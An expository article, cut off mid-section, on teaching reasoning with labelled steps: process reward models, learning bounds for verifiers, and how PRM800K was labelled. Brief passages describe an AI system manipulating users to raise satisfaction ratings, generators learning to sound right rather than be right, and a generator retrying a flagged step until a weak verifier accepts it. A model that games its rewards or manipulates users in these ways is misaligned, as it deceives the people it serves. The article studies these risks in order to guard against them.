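# Specifying a Cognitive Capacity Through Labelled Examples of Correct and Incorrect Reasoning

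## Reasoning, its answers, and what a labelled example shows

Supervised learning builds a program from examples instead of written rules. Someone collects inputs, gives each one a label, which is the output a correct program would produce, and runs a learning algorithm that adjusts a model until its outputs come close to the labels. The inputs and their labels make up the training set. For example, a spam filter can be trained on thousands of emails that people have sorted into spam and ordinary mail. Its makers care about generalisation, meaning how well the filter does on emails outside the training set.

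A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and it can learn in the same way from questions paired with answers. Such a training set specifies which answer each question should get. The training algorithm computes a penalty for the difference between the model's output and the label, then changes the model to lower the penalty. If the labels cover only answers, the penalty does not depend on how the model arrived at its output. Two methods that give the same answers on the training set therefore incur the same penalty, and which one the model learns depends on other things, such as the form of the model and the details of the algorithm. This matters a good deal to anyone who wants to teach a way of thinking, though it hardly matters for a spam filter.

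### Cancelling digits

In his foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), the mathematician Doron Zeilberger retells a story about a probability course for engineering students. The lecturer, Haim Shapira, got the answer 16/64 and "simplified" it by crossing out both 6s, which left 1/4, the correct value. No student commented for more than a minute and a half.

Cancelling a common digit is invalid, since 16 means ten plus six and a common digit is not a common factor. Weisstein's *Anomalous Cancellation* lists the only four proper fractions with two-digit numerators and denominators for which it still gives the right answer. These are in the first four rows of the table, and the fifth row is an ordinary fraction for comparison.

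| Fraction | After crossing out the shared digit | Greatest common divisor | Properly reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/64 | 1/4 | 16 | 1/4 |
| 19/95 | 1/5 | 19 | 1/5 |
| 26/65 | 2/5 | 13 | 2/5 |
| 49/98 | 4/8 | 49 | 1/2 |
| 12/24 | 1/4 | 12 | 1/2 |

The four fractions all satisfy the same equation. If the numerator has digits $a$ and $b$ and the denominator has digits $b$ and $c$, the fraction is $(10a+b)/(10b+c)$, and crossing out $b$ leaves $a/c$. The two are equal exactly when $c(10a+b) = a(10b+c)$, which simplifies to $c(9a+b) = 10ab$. For 16/64, both sides equal 60. For 12/24, the left side is 44 and the right side is 20.

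Suppose a teacher builds a training set from the four lucky fractions, with their values as labels. A learner that crosses out digits gets every label right, and so does one that divides top and bottom by their greatest common divisor. (This assumes the grader compares values. One that compares strings would reject 4/8 where it expected 1/2, and so would happen to distinguish the two learners.) Weisstein counts 2,844 such fractions with up to four digits in the numerator and denominator, so the teacher could supply thousands of examples that both methods would still answer correctly.

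Adding 12/24 to the set distinguishes crossing out digits from reducing properly, because crossing out the 2s gives 1/4 and the label is 1/2. The teacher could instead keep 16/64, have the learner write out its working, and mark the crossing-out as wrong. Marking that step would also catch a learner that crosses out digits on the four lucky fractions and reduces every other fraction properly. Such a learner gets every two-digit fraction right, so no answer label on those fractions could expose it.

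Language models do produce solutions of this sort. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. A man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? The model multiplies 3 by 2 to get 6 masks a day, writes that "there are 2 days in a day", then multiplies 6 by 2 and gets the correct answer, 12.

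### Traces, labels and the models that use them

The working in that solution is a reasoning trace, a written sequence of steps that leads from a problem to an answer, which is its last step. A step is one of the pieces someone has divided the trace into. A gold trace is one that an expert has supplied or approved as a model of correct reasoning. For 16/64, a gold trace might read: "16 goes into 64 four times; divide top and bottom by 16; the result is 1/4." These terms describe written text. Uesato and colleagues caution that a written trace need not represent the computation inside the model that wrote it.

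Outcome supervision trains a model on a label for the final answer only, while process supervision trains it on labels for the individual steps. Ought, an organisation that was building the AI research assistant Elicit, placed machine-learning systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based, and Uesato and colleagues later applied the distinction to mathematics. They also class plain imitation of gold traces as process-based, because the model learns to reproduce the working as well as the answer.

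Most of this work uses two kinds of model: a generator, which writes reasoning traces, and a verifier, which judges whether a trace, or a step in it, is correct. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a generator write many candidate solutions to each school maths problem, then kept the one that a trained verifier ranked highest. A process reward model is a verifier that scores each step. It usually reads the problem and the steps so far, then outputs a probability that the latest step is correct. To compare whole solutions, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, multiply these probabilities, so one low step score gives the whole solution a low score. For example, three steps scored 0.99, 0.2 and 0.99 give about 0.2. Developers use such scores to choose among finished traces, or as a reward when they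 train the generator further.

Step labels therefore carry information that answer labels lack. How much depends on three decisions: what counts as a step, what standard a correct step must meet, and which problems that standard applies to.

### What counts as a step

According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), the vast majority of published work starts a new step at every blank line, which can split a piece of code, a long algebraic derivation or a list of cases. Lightman and colleagues avoided some of this problem by training their generator to put each step on its own line. *TRACES* (2026) surveys the alternatives, which include splitting at every sentence, splitting according to the generator's uncertainty about what comes next, and prompting a model to divide the text. It finds no agreed definition of a step in the literature and settles for delimiters.

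Other researchers divide a trace into steps by content. The segmentation rules in *StepWiser* (2025) require each chunk to serve one clear objective, such as setting up an equation or completing a self-contained calculation, and a new chunk to start when the purpose changes. The instructions in *AbductionBench* (2026) are to keep a trace's own numbering if it has any, and otherwise to treat one inferential move as one step. This is closer to what a teacher would mean by a step, but a person or program has to recognise each inferential move. *Reasoning Jury* points out that a language model asked to divide a long trace may do so differently on a second attempt, and may alter the text.

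How a trace is divided into steps determines what a label attaches to. Consider the trace "Both numbers contain a 6. Cross out the 6s. That leaves 1/4." If it is divided into three steps and the second is marked wrong, the learner can see where the error is. If the whole trace is one step marked wrong, the label covers a true observation, a bad move and a true conclusion, and it can't show which of them is at fault, however carefully the expert read the trace.

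### By what standard a step is correct

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, count a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what comes before. Crossing out the 6s in 16/64 gives the true conclusion 1/4, but the step is erroneous because it does not follow from anything earlier in the trace. If earlier steps had established that $c(9a+b) = 10ab$ for these digits, and that this equation guarantees the result, the same step would be correct, so a step's correctness depends on the steps before it.

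For a related reason, Jia and colleagues label prefixes, where a prefix is the question plus the first $t$ steps. Let $y_t$ be 1 if the prefix contains an error and 0 if it does not. Once $y_t$ is 1 it stays 1, since adding steps to a flawed argument does not remove the flaw, and the whole trace is sound only if $y_t$ is 0 to the end. They exclude traces in which later steps correct earlier errors, which need separate treatment. Labelling prefixes avoids having to judge each step after the first mistake on its own. Those steps build on the mistake, so it is unclear what it would mean for one of them to be correct. For example, people may disagree about whether a line that does flawless arithmetic on a wrong number is a good step. Under the prefix convention, the position of the first wrong step, if there is one, determines all the labels on a trace. Researchers call this a first-error label.

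A rival standard looks forward. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a step as the probability of eventual success:

$$q_t = \Pr(\text{final answer is correct} \mid x, s_1, \ldots, s_t),$$

where $x$ is the problem and $s_1, \ldots, s_t$ are the steps so far. On 16/64 the two standards give opposite verdicts. By the first, crossing out the 6s is an error. By the second it earns a nearly perfect score, because it has already produced the right answer and hardly anything can still go wrong. The disagreement can run the other way too. Someone who multiplies top and bottom by 7 to get 112/448 has taken a valid step, but a weak generator may now be less likely to finish the problem correctly.

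The term "process reward model" is used both for models that estimate eventual success and for models that judge whether a step is correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) notes that some of the literature uses the first meaning, and adopts the second. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a model as estimating whether a step is "useful or correct", which does not specify which meaning is intended. It also warns that rewarding plausible-looking steps instead of valid ones may teach a generator to sound right while it becomes less reliable.

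People who label steps by hand need the standard in words, and small differences in wording matter. Uesato and colleagues asked their annotators to find the first major mistake, which they defined as a step that expresses incorrect information or that a solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. A literal-minded annotator could accept "16/64 = 1/4, crossing out the 6s", because the equation is true and there is nothing to undo. The same annotator could mark "shared digits always cancel" as a false statement, even though the reasoning is equally bad in both.

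### Over which problems the standard holds

Crossing out the shared $b$ in $ab/bc$ correctly gives $a/c$ (for nonzero $b$ and $c$), because $ab$ means $a$ times $b$. Crossing out the 6s in 16/64 is a mistake, since the digits of a number are not multiplied together and 16 means ten plus six. If a training set contained only algebraic examples like the first, crossing out would be labelled correct every time, and a learner could not tell from the labels when it is wrong.

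Whether cancelling digits gives the right answer depends on notation. *Characterising Solutions of Anomalous Cancellation* (2023) ties it to the number of digits and the base of the fraction. Weisstein notes that no two-digit fraction works in a prime base, so a teacher who wrote numbers in base 7 could not assemble the misleading training set of four.

Gold traces leave gaps of the same kind. As the table shows, the greatest common divisor in 16/64, 19/95, 49/98 and 12/24 is the numerator, so an expert reducing them properly writes "divide top and bottom by 16", "by 19", "by 49" and "by 12". Every step is valid, but a learner could still infer the rule "divide by the numerator", which fits all four traces and fails on 26/65, where the right divisor is 13. The expert could close this particular gap by including 26/65 or by writing down how to find the divisor as well as what it is. But the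 expert has to notice the gap first, and someone who has reduced fractions correctly since childhood may never have thought of the wrong rule.

### Where nobody can check the answer

With fractions, all these gaps can be repaired, because anyone can compute the value of 12/24, prove that crossing out digits is invalid, and state exactly which expressions the proof covers. In *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sort training data by what checks it. A program can check a numerical answer or a formal proof. An environment can check a task such as repairing software, because the final state shows whether the repair worked. Much else, including medical advice and questions of safety, has no deterministic check, so someone has to judge it. They argue that the judge then becomes part of the data, and that whoever releases the data should also release the judge's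 criteria and the record of disagreements.

Uesato and colleagues expect outcome and process supervision to agree more closely in mathematics than in other subjects, because a wrong step in a calculation usually spoils the answer. Digit-cancelling, for example, rarely works. In other domains, they point out, bad conduct can improve the measured outcome. A system that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings than one that helps them. Their general rule is to supervise outcomes where a reliable and complete measure exists, and to supervise the process where it does not. However, people can supervise only the steps they understand, which limits how far the rule can be applied.

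Ethics, strategy and philosophy are hard cases under that rule. A strategic decision may take years to play out, happens only once and depends partly on luck, so a poor argument can precede a victory. Most moral and philosophical questions have no answer key. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with the computer engineer Wei Dai, discusses the worry that the philosophical and strategic competence of AI systems will lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science. One plausible reason to expect a lag is that philosophy has very few checkable answers to use as labels, while mathematics and programming have many.

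Labels on the steps seem to be the natural substitute, and people have begun to rate philosophical arguments to provide them, though each of the three decisions is harder for such arguments. A step in a moral argument may be a distinction, an analogy or an appeal to intuition, and two competent readers may divide the same paragraph differently. They may also disagree about whether a step is good, with no proof to settle it, and about whether a principle that holds between friends also holds between states.

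The loss of test cases like 12/24 may be the most serious. That fraction refutes digit-cancelling because everyone accepts that its value is 1/2. A counterexample to a moral principle persuades only readers who share the verdict about the case. A utilitarian told that the theory permits killing one patient to save five may reply that the theory is right and the intuition against the killing is mistaken. Whoever labels that exchange has to decide whether the reply is an error, and so has to take a side in the dispute.

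## How much labelled traces can settle in theory

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman made up the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and first examined before some chosen future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if all emeralds are grue, the ones not examined before that date are blue.

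Saul Kripke gave an arithmetical version in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Kripke asked what fact about this person could make it true that they had meant addition all along. A training set raises the simpler problem that more than one rule will fit the labels, however many traces an expert labels.

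*Language Identification in the Limit* (E. Mark Gold, 1967) examines what a learner could achieve with an endless supply of examples. The learner sees sentences of an unknown language one at a time, guesses the language after each, and succeeds if it eventually settles on the right one. Suppose the sentences are strings of the letter a. One language contains only "a", the next contains "a" and "aa", and so on, and one more contains every such string. If the learner sees only genuine sentences, no strategy works for all of these languages. A learner that always guesses the smallest language that fits will never settle on the infinite one. If it guesses the infinite language after seeing "aaa", the true language may stop at "aaa", and no genuine sentence will show that the guess was too large. The learner could rule out that guess if it saw "aaaa" labelled as a non-sentence. Gold proved that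 genuine sentences alone are not enough for any family that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. Sentences and labelled non-sentences together are enough for very broad families.

Correct traces resemble Gold's genuine sentences, and traces with marked errors resemble his non-sentences. Gold allowed unlimited examples and required an exactly correct answer. Later learning theorists usually accept a rule that is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that with high probability it makes few errors, and study how many examples are needed to learn one.

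### Choosing among candidate verifiers

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) study this question for traces in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their verifier takes a problem and a prefix of a trace, and outputs "yes" if the last step legitimately follows from the earlier ones. To check a whole trace, one runs the verifier on each prefix in turn. The verifier accepts the trace if every output is "yes". Otherwise, the first "no" serves as a first-error label. The verifier doesn't check whether the trace makes progress towards a solution, so a trace that keeps restating the problem could pass.

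The learner starts with a class $H$ of candidate verifiers, and Balcan and colleagues assume that one of them, $h^*$, is perfect. For example, suppose an expert regards some of 20 named rules of inference as valid, and counts a step as correct if it applies a valid rule. Each way of sorting the rules into valid and invalid gives one candidate, so the class has $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) members.

In the simplest setting, the training traces are a random sample from some fixed source. Some are correct and some faulty, and each has a correct first-error label. The learner picks any verifier in $H$ that reproduces all the labels. On a new trace, the chosen verifier errs if it reports a different first error from $h^*$, even if both reject the trace. Balcan and colleagues show that

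$$m = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

training traces are enough to ensure, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that the chosen verifier errs on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of new traces from the same source.

In the proof, a verifier that errs on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of traces gets one random trace right with probability below $1-\epsilon$, so it gets all $m$ right with probability below $(1-\epsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\epsilon m}$. The class contains at most $|H|$ verifiers this bad, so the probability that at least one of them fits all the labels is at most $|H|e^{-\epsilon m}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the formula. If no bad verifier fits the labels, any verifier the learner picks that does fit them errs on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of traces, and there is always one to pick because $h^*$ fits.

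With 20 rules, $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the formula gives $(13.86 + 4.61)/0.05$, or about 370 traces. With 40 rules the class is about a million times larger, but the number of traces needed rises only to about 650, because it grows with the logarithm of $|H|$.

The proof assumes that training traces and future traces come from the same source. This rules out the cases that Goodman and Kripke raise, so the proof does not refute them. If one sum in twenty from that source involves a number of 57 or more, the probability that 100 random training sums all miss such numbers is only 0.6%. If such numbers never come up, the learner may learn quaddition instead of addition, but its error rate will still be zero. Grue violates the assumption because all the evidence comes from before the date and the predictions concern what comes after it.

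The bound is too large to give a useful guarantee for a neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters. Such a network has up to $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ settings, so the formula requires about 220 billion labelled traces. A real network may need far fewer, because the bound holds for every class of that size and every source of traces. The bound is more useful to someone choosing among a modest number of ready-made verifiers. For example, if one of 1,000 prompts makes a language model a perfect judge of traces, about 230 labelled traces are enough at the same $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. For infinite classes, Balcan and colleagues replace $\ln|H|$ with a multiple of $d \log T$, where $T$ is the maximum length of a trace and $d$ is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of prefixes that its members can label in every possible combination.

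### Correct traces in place of faulty ones

A verifier that meets this guarantee may still be easy to fool. Suppose it flags the fourth step of a generator's trace as wrong, and the generator keeps rewriting that step until the verifier accepts the trace. The rewritten traces no longer come from the source of the training set, so the 5% limit doesn't cover them. Even if the verifier accepted each faulty rewrite with an independent probability of 5%, a generator that produced only faulty rewrites would have a better than even chance of getting one accepted within 14 attempts.

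Balcan and colleagues therefore set a stricter goal. The verifier must reject every faulty trace, whatever produced it, on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of problems. The learner now trains only on gold traces. Whether this can work depends on how many correct traces each problem has and whether the learner sees them all.

A learner that sees every correct trace can identify the faulty ones without further labels, because any trace missing from the complete list is faulty. Suppose an expert accepts exactly two traces for solving $2x + 6 = 10$, "$2x = 4$, then $x = 2$" and "$x + 3 = 5$, then $x = 2$", and a generator can choose among 1,000 possible steps at each point. The two traces form a tree with two branches, and any step that leaves the tree is faulty. At the start, 2 steps stay on the tree and 998 leave it. After either correct first step, 1 stays and 999 leave. The two correct traces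 therefore determine the labels of 3,000 prefixes, of which 2,996 are faulty.

Those 3,000 labels determine the correctness of all one million possible two-step traces, because every faulty trace leaves the tree at some step, and the prefix ending at that step has a label. A verifier that accepts a faulty trace for this problem must therefore contradict at least one label. The earlier proof then applies with problems in place of traces, and 370 problems with complete lists are enough for the class of $2^{20}$ verifiers.

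The method depends on the list being complete. "$4x + 12 = 20$" is a valid consequence of the equation, but it isn't on the expert's list, so the learner treats it as faulty. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier cannot approve legitimate traces that the expert did not supply, but point out that it steers a generator away from valid steps that lead nowhere. If each problem has a single gold trace, a program can use the verifier to construct that trace by trying every possible step until the verifier accepts one, then doing the same for the next. This takes at most 2,000 attempts for a two-step trace with 1,000 options per step, but is impractical when a step can be any English sentence.

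A proof in ordinary English has too many acceptable wordings for anyone to list. Balcan and colleagues therefore also consider a learner that gets one random correct trace per problem. To avoid accepting anything faulty, it accepts a trace only if every verifier that fits the training data accepts it. Since $h^*$ is one of those verifiers, everything the learner accepts is correct. In exchange it may reject many correct traces. To ensure that it rejects at most a fraction $\eta$ of the correct traces on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of problems, their proof needs

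$$m = \frac{|H|\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{\eta\,\epsilon}$$

traces. Here the number grows with $|H|$ itself. For $2^{20}$ verifiers, accepting at least half of the correct traces on 95% of problems takes about 29 million training traces by this formula.

A better learning algorithm could not avoid this in general. Balcan and colleagues construct a class in which the possible traces for one problem fall into $|H|$ groups, and each verifier rejects one group and accepts the rest. After $|H|/4$ correct traces, at least three quarters of the groups are still unseen, and any of them could be the faulty one. A verifier that accepts at least half of the correct traces has to accept at least a third of the unseen groups, so it accepts the faulty group with a probability of at least one third. For $2^{20}$ verifiers, 262,144 correct traces are too few. This is Gold's difficulty again, since a group may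 be missing from the examples because it is faulty or because it has not come up yet. One trace from the faulty group, marked as faulty, would be enough to identify $h^*$.

| Training data | Guarantee | For $2^{20}$ verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and faulty traces with first-error labels | Errs on at most 5% of new traces from the same source | 370 traces are enough |
| Every correct trace for each problem | Accepts all correct traces and no faulty ones on 95% of problems | 370 problems are enough |
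| One random correct trace per problem | Accepts no faulty traces and at least half of the correct ones on 95% of problems | 262,144 traces are too few for some classes |

The 20 rules of inference are much easier to learn from correct traces. The learner can list the rules it has seen used and accept only traces that use no others. It errs only by rejecting traces that use a valid rule it has not yet seen. This works because the class is closed under intersection, which means that for any two verifiers in the class, the verifier that accepts only what both accept is also in the class. For such classes, Balcan and colleagues show that the number of correct traces needed again grows with $\log|H|$. The class in which each verifier rejects one group isn't closed under intersection, since intersecting two of its members gives a verifier that rejects two groups.

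Correct examples may be enough to convey a standard that lists permitted moves, as a formal proof system does, but they are a poor way to convey one that permits everything except certain fallacies. The standard for much informal reasoning seems closer to the second kind, which is a reason to include flawed traces in a training set for it.

### Trading one kind of error for the other

A verifier makes a soundness error when it accepts an incorrect step, and a completeness error when it rejects a correct one. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies the trade-off between the two. Instead of assuming a fixed source of traces, it lets an adversary, who can see how the learner has done so far, choose each trace. The learner reports the first wrong step and the expert reveals the right answer. The learner's errors accumulate over the whole sequence.

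If both kinds of error count equally, the learner can take a majority vote among the candidates that have agreed with the expert so far. When the majority is wrong, the learner discards every candidate that voted with it, which is at least half of those remaining. It therefore makes at most $\log_2|H|$ errors, or 20 for a class of $2^{20}$ candidates.

A learner that must never make a soundness error can accept a step only if every remaining candidate accepts it. Each wrong rejection may eliminate only one candidate. For some classes, this leads to $|H| - 1$ errors, which is 1,048,575 when $|H| = 2^{20}$.

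Balcan and colleagues then allow the learner a fixed number $k$ of soundness errors. They prove that the fewest total errors a deterministic learner can guarantee equals a quantity they call the soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension. For a finite class, this is at most the largest whole number $M$ for which

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k+1}\binom{M}{i} \le |H|.$$

With $|H| = 2^{20}$, the formula gives these limits:

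| Soundness errors allowed | Limit on total errors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 | 1,447 |
| 2 | 184 |
| 3 | 71 |
| 19 or more | 20 |

Allowing the first few soundness errors reduces the total number of errors by far the most. For the hardest class, the reduction is even larger than it appears in the table. If each verifier forbids only one trace, a learner that may make one soundness error can accept every trace until it makes that error, which identifies the forbidden trace. The learner therefore makes one error in total instead of about a million.

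How many soundness errors to allow depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Balcan and colleagues argue that in law and medicine a soundness error is usually worse, because later steps build on the faulty one, while a generator whose correct step is rejected can usually try again. They also solve a version in which each kind of error has its own weight and the learner minimises the weighted total.

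### When the verifier steers the generator

Retrying makes even a weak generator useful. Suppose a generator has a 50% chance of writing a correct next step whenever its earlier steps are correct. It completes a correct 20-step trace about once in a million attempts. If a perfect verifier checks each step and the generator gets up to 20 attempts per step, the chance that it fails all 20 at a given step is about one in a million, so the whole trace fails less than 0.002% of the time.

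Balcan and colleagues relate a learned verifier's mistakes to the behaviour of the system that combines it with a generator. The verifier's soundness errors determine how often the system produces an incorrect trace. Its completeness errors mainly increase how often the generator runs out of attempts and the system outputs "I don't know".

One way to train such a verifier is behaviour cloning, which fits the verifier to recordings of an expert checking the generator's steps. Balcan and colleagues prove that this can fail by constructing a generator that draws most of its steps from a very large pool containing a single bad step, and occasionally draws from a smaller pool in which a sizeable fraction of the steps are bad. If a verifier rejects a correct step, the generator becomes much more likely to propose the one bad step from the large pool.

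The expert never rejects a correct step, so the recordings don't show what the generator does after such a rejection, and they almost certainly don't contain the bad step. The learned verifier will eventually reject a correct step from the smaller pool, and the generator will then propose a bad step that was never labelled in the verifier's training data. The verifier could avoid accepting bad steps by rejecting every unfamiliar step from the large pool, but it would then reject a great many correct ones.

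With $m$ recordings and a class of VC dimension $d$, a verifier trained this way has either a large rate of completeness errors or a soundness error rate of at least the order of $d/m$. If the expert instead labels steps that come up while the learner does the checking, the bad step appears in training with its label. The soundness error rate then falls to about $1/m$, with completeness errors at about $d/m$. For $d = 100$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the soundness error rate is roughly 0.01% instead of 1%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

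The theorem shows that some generator behaves this badly, but not that language models do. It seems plausible, though, that a model told that a correct step is wrong would replace it with something worse. A fixed training set can sometimes be enough. If it contains every correct trace for each problem, it can be used to label any prefix the generator produces during training, and Balcan and colleagues show that it can then replace the expert. So the data can be collected in advance, but they must be enough to label new prefixes, and recordings of an expert's past decisions are not.

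### Whether answers could do the same work

All of these results assume that steps are labelled. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask how much harder it is to learn from outcomes alone. They work in reinforcement learning, where a generator moves through a series of states by choosing steps, each of which earns a reward. The learner sees every reward under process supervision, but only their total under outcome supervision.

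Their method is to fill in the missing rewards. The learner looks for a reward function, out of a class $\mathcal{R}$, whose step rewards add up as closely as possible to the observed totals. It then gives those estimates to any algorithm that was designed for step rewards. Suppose it has $n$ traces of $T$ steps, and the class contains the true reward function. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its estimate of another generator's average total reward is off by at most a constant times

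$$T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\ln(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The number of traces needed for a given accuracy therefore grows with the cube of $T$, so doubling the length of the traces requires about eight times as many. Outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision in the sense that this growth is polynomial.

The condition is in $C$, which measures how well the training traces cover what the new generator does. $C$ is the largest ratio, across all combinations of state and step, of how often the new generator produces a combination to how often it occurred in the generator that supplied the data. For example, in a 20-step task with two options at each step, the state might be just the number of steps taken. If the data come from random choices and the new generator always takes the first option, every ratio is at most 2. Comparing whole traces would give a ratio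 of $2^{20}$, since any particular sequence appears only once in about a million traces in the data. Earlier analyses usually needed coverage of whole traces, so needing only coverage of single steps is a substantial improvement.

The improvement disappears if the state records everything written so far, as it usually does for a language model. The last state then contains the whole trace, so $C$ is also $2^{20}$ in the example. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie make this point about a common method of training language models on preferences, where each token is a step. Their theorem helps with written reasoning only if many different texts can count as the same state, for example because they establish the same equation.

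The theorem also concerns total rewards, which can be accurate even when the rewards assigned to individual steps are wrong. If every trace passes through the same two stages, and each stage actually earns 0.5, the totals fit rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 just as well. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie note that errors of opposite sign can cancel in this way. Their proof shows that when many routes lead through the same state, such errors can't vary much from one route to another without affecting the totals. This is enough to compare generators by the reward they will earn, but not to decide whether a given step, such as crossing out the 6s in 16/64, is valid.

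Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also study rewards computed by having a model finish the solution from a given step. The reward for a step can be the expected outcome after it, or its advantage, which is the expected outcome after the step minus the expected outcome before it. Both rewards are based on eventual success, not on whether the step is valid. They prove that maximising the exact advantage, for any choice of the model that finishes the solutions, leads to a generator with the best possible outcomes. Rewarding the expected outcome itself can lead to a worse generator.

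### How far back an answer can reach

In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about what outcomes can reveal. Emadi treats a chain of reasoning like a production line where inspectors test only the finished product, and asks how many test results the inspectors need to tell whether a particular early stage went well.

In a simple case, a partial solution is either on track or off track, and each further step has a 5% probability of switching it. After 20 steps, a solution that started on track is on track about 56% of the time, compared with about 44% for one that started off track. After 50 steps the figures are about 50.3% and 49.7%, so the final result contains almost no information about how the solution started.

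Emadi measures the difference between two distributions with a statistic called the chi-squared divergence, which in this example is proportional to the square of the gap. Let $\Delta^2$ be the divergence between a good and a bad version of a step, immediately after it, and suppose each later step preserves at most a fraction $r$ of the divergence. (In the example, $r = 0.9^2 = 0.81$.) With $n$ final results, one can reliably judge only steps that lie within about

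$$\frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/r)}$$

steps of the end. Emadi calls this distance the critical horizon. For $r = 0.9$, $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and a million results, it is about 110 steps. For $r = 0.7$ it is about 32. Doubling the number of results adds fewer than 7 steps when $r = 0.9$, because the horizon grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Running many solutions in parallel from the same point doesn't help much either, since their results tend to be correlated. If the correlation is 0.1, any number of them is worth at most 10 independent ones.

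This does not contradict the theorem of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie. Emadi places his model outside their coverage condition because its coverage ratio grows exponentially with the length of the chain. The two results also address different questions. If a bad early step hardly changes the final outcome, a learner judged only by outcomes loses very little by ignoring it. The step matters much more to someone who wants to know whether the reasoning was valid, and they cannot determine that from outcomes.

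Emadi's horizon depends heavily on $r$, which varies from one kind of reasoning to another. If an early error always makes the answer wrong and later steps introduce no errors of their own, the signal doesn't fade and the answer reveals the early error at any distance. In loose arguments, where writers often recover from a bad start or go wrong after a good one, the signal should fade much faster.

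Emadi also points out a problem with adding up step scores. If each of 100 steps has an independent 99% chance of being correct, the expected number of correct steps is 99, but the chance that all of them are correct is only about 37%. A method that maximises the sum may therefore yield invalid traces in which nearly every step is correct.

His remedy is to check some of the steps along the way. A label halfway through a trace gives information about the steps before it without waiting for the final answer. If the signal fades at the same rate everywhere, evenly spaced checks make the hardest step as easy as possible to judge. If it fades faster in some places, the checks should be closer together there. An expert with limited time may therefore not need to label every step. For long traces, however, this reduces the labelling only modestly, because the number of checks needed to keep the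 number of examples manageable grows almost in proportion to the trace's length.

### If the expert makes mistakes

Both papers by Balcan and colleagues mostly assume that the class contains a perfect verifier and that the expert's labels always agree with it. Emadi likewise treats step labels as the truth. The results depend heavily on these assumptions. If an expert mislabels 1% of traces at random, the chance that all 370 labels in the earlier example are right is only about 2.4%. If any label is wrong, $h^*$ disagrees with it, and a learner that must fit every label will reject $h^*$.

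When no verifier in the class agrees with every label, the natural choice is the one that contradicts the fewest. Balcan and colleagues give a bound for this case, but the number of traces required grows with $1/\epsilon^2$ instead of $1/\epsilon$. Using the constants from their proof, the requirement for $2^{20}$ verifiers rises from 370 traces to about 15,300. The guarantee is also weaker, since it only places the learned verifier's error rate within 5 percentage points of the best verifier's. If the best verifier is wrong on 10% of traces, the learned one may be wrong on 15%.

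In that result, an error means a disagreement with the label. If an expert's mistakes are random and each trace still gets the right label more often than not, the perfect verifier has the fewest expected disagreements, and with enough labels the learner will favour it. But if an expert always overlooks the same fallacy, the labels fit a verifier that accepts traces containing it, and more labels from that expert make the learner more likely to choose that verifier.

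The guarantee that the learner never accepts a faulty trace is especially sensitive to labelling errors. If the expert approves one trace that uses an invalid rule, the learner that collects rules of inference from correct traces adds that rule to its list and accepts it from then on. Approving a step that uses none of the 20 rules is worse, because it leaves no candidate that fits the training data. Read literally, the instruction to accept whatever all the fitting candidates accept would then let every trace through.

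The verifiers in both papers also judge each step from the problem and the steps before it. This suits a calculation better than an essay, where a definition may look arbitrary until the author uses it several pages later. Emadi mentions proof steps that look irregular but turn out to be valid in context. An expert who has read to the end may therefore give different labels from one who stops at each step, and a verifier given only the problem and earlier steps may be unable to reproduce the first expert's labels. If two experts disagree about one rule and share the work equally, no verifier in the class fits their labels, because each one contradicts about half of the labels on traces that depend on that rule, however many traces the experts label.

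## How people label the steps of a solution

Balcan and colleagues mostly assume an expert whose labels are always right. In practice, hired labellers follow written instructions, and researchers decide which traces the labellers see and when they may stop reading. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a widely used set of about 800,000 steps labelled in this way. Its problems come from MATH, a collection of 12,500 problems, many at competition level, whose final answers a program can check.

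### Collecting the labels

One version of GPT-4 generated all the traces in PRM800K. A labeller saw a problem, its correct final answer and a trace, and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. Lightman and colleagues supplied the answer because it could help labellers notice their own misunderstandings. They withheld worked solutions to avoid biasing labellers towards one route.

In the first phase, labellers judged several alternative next steps at each point, and the trace continued from a randomly chosen positive one. If every alternative was negative, they could write a step themselves. This process was slow, the alternatives were often repetitive, and many traces got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that hardly advanced the solution. This phase produced only about 5% of the labels. In the second phase, labellers received complete traces and stopped at the first negative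 step.

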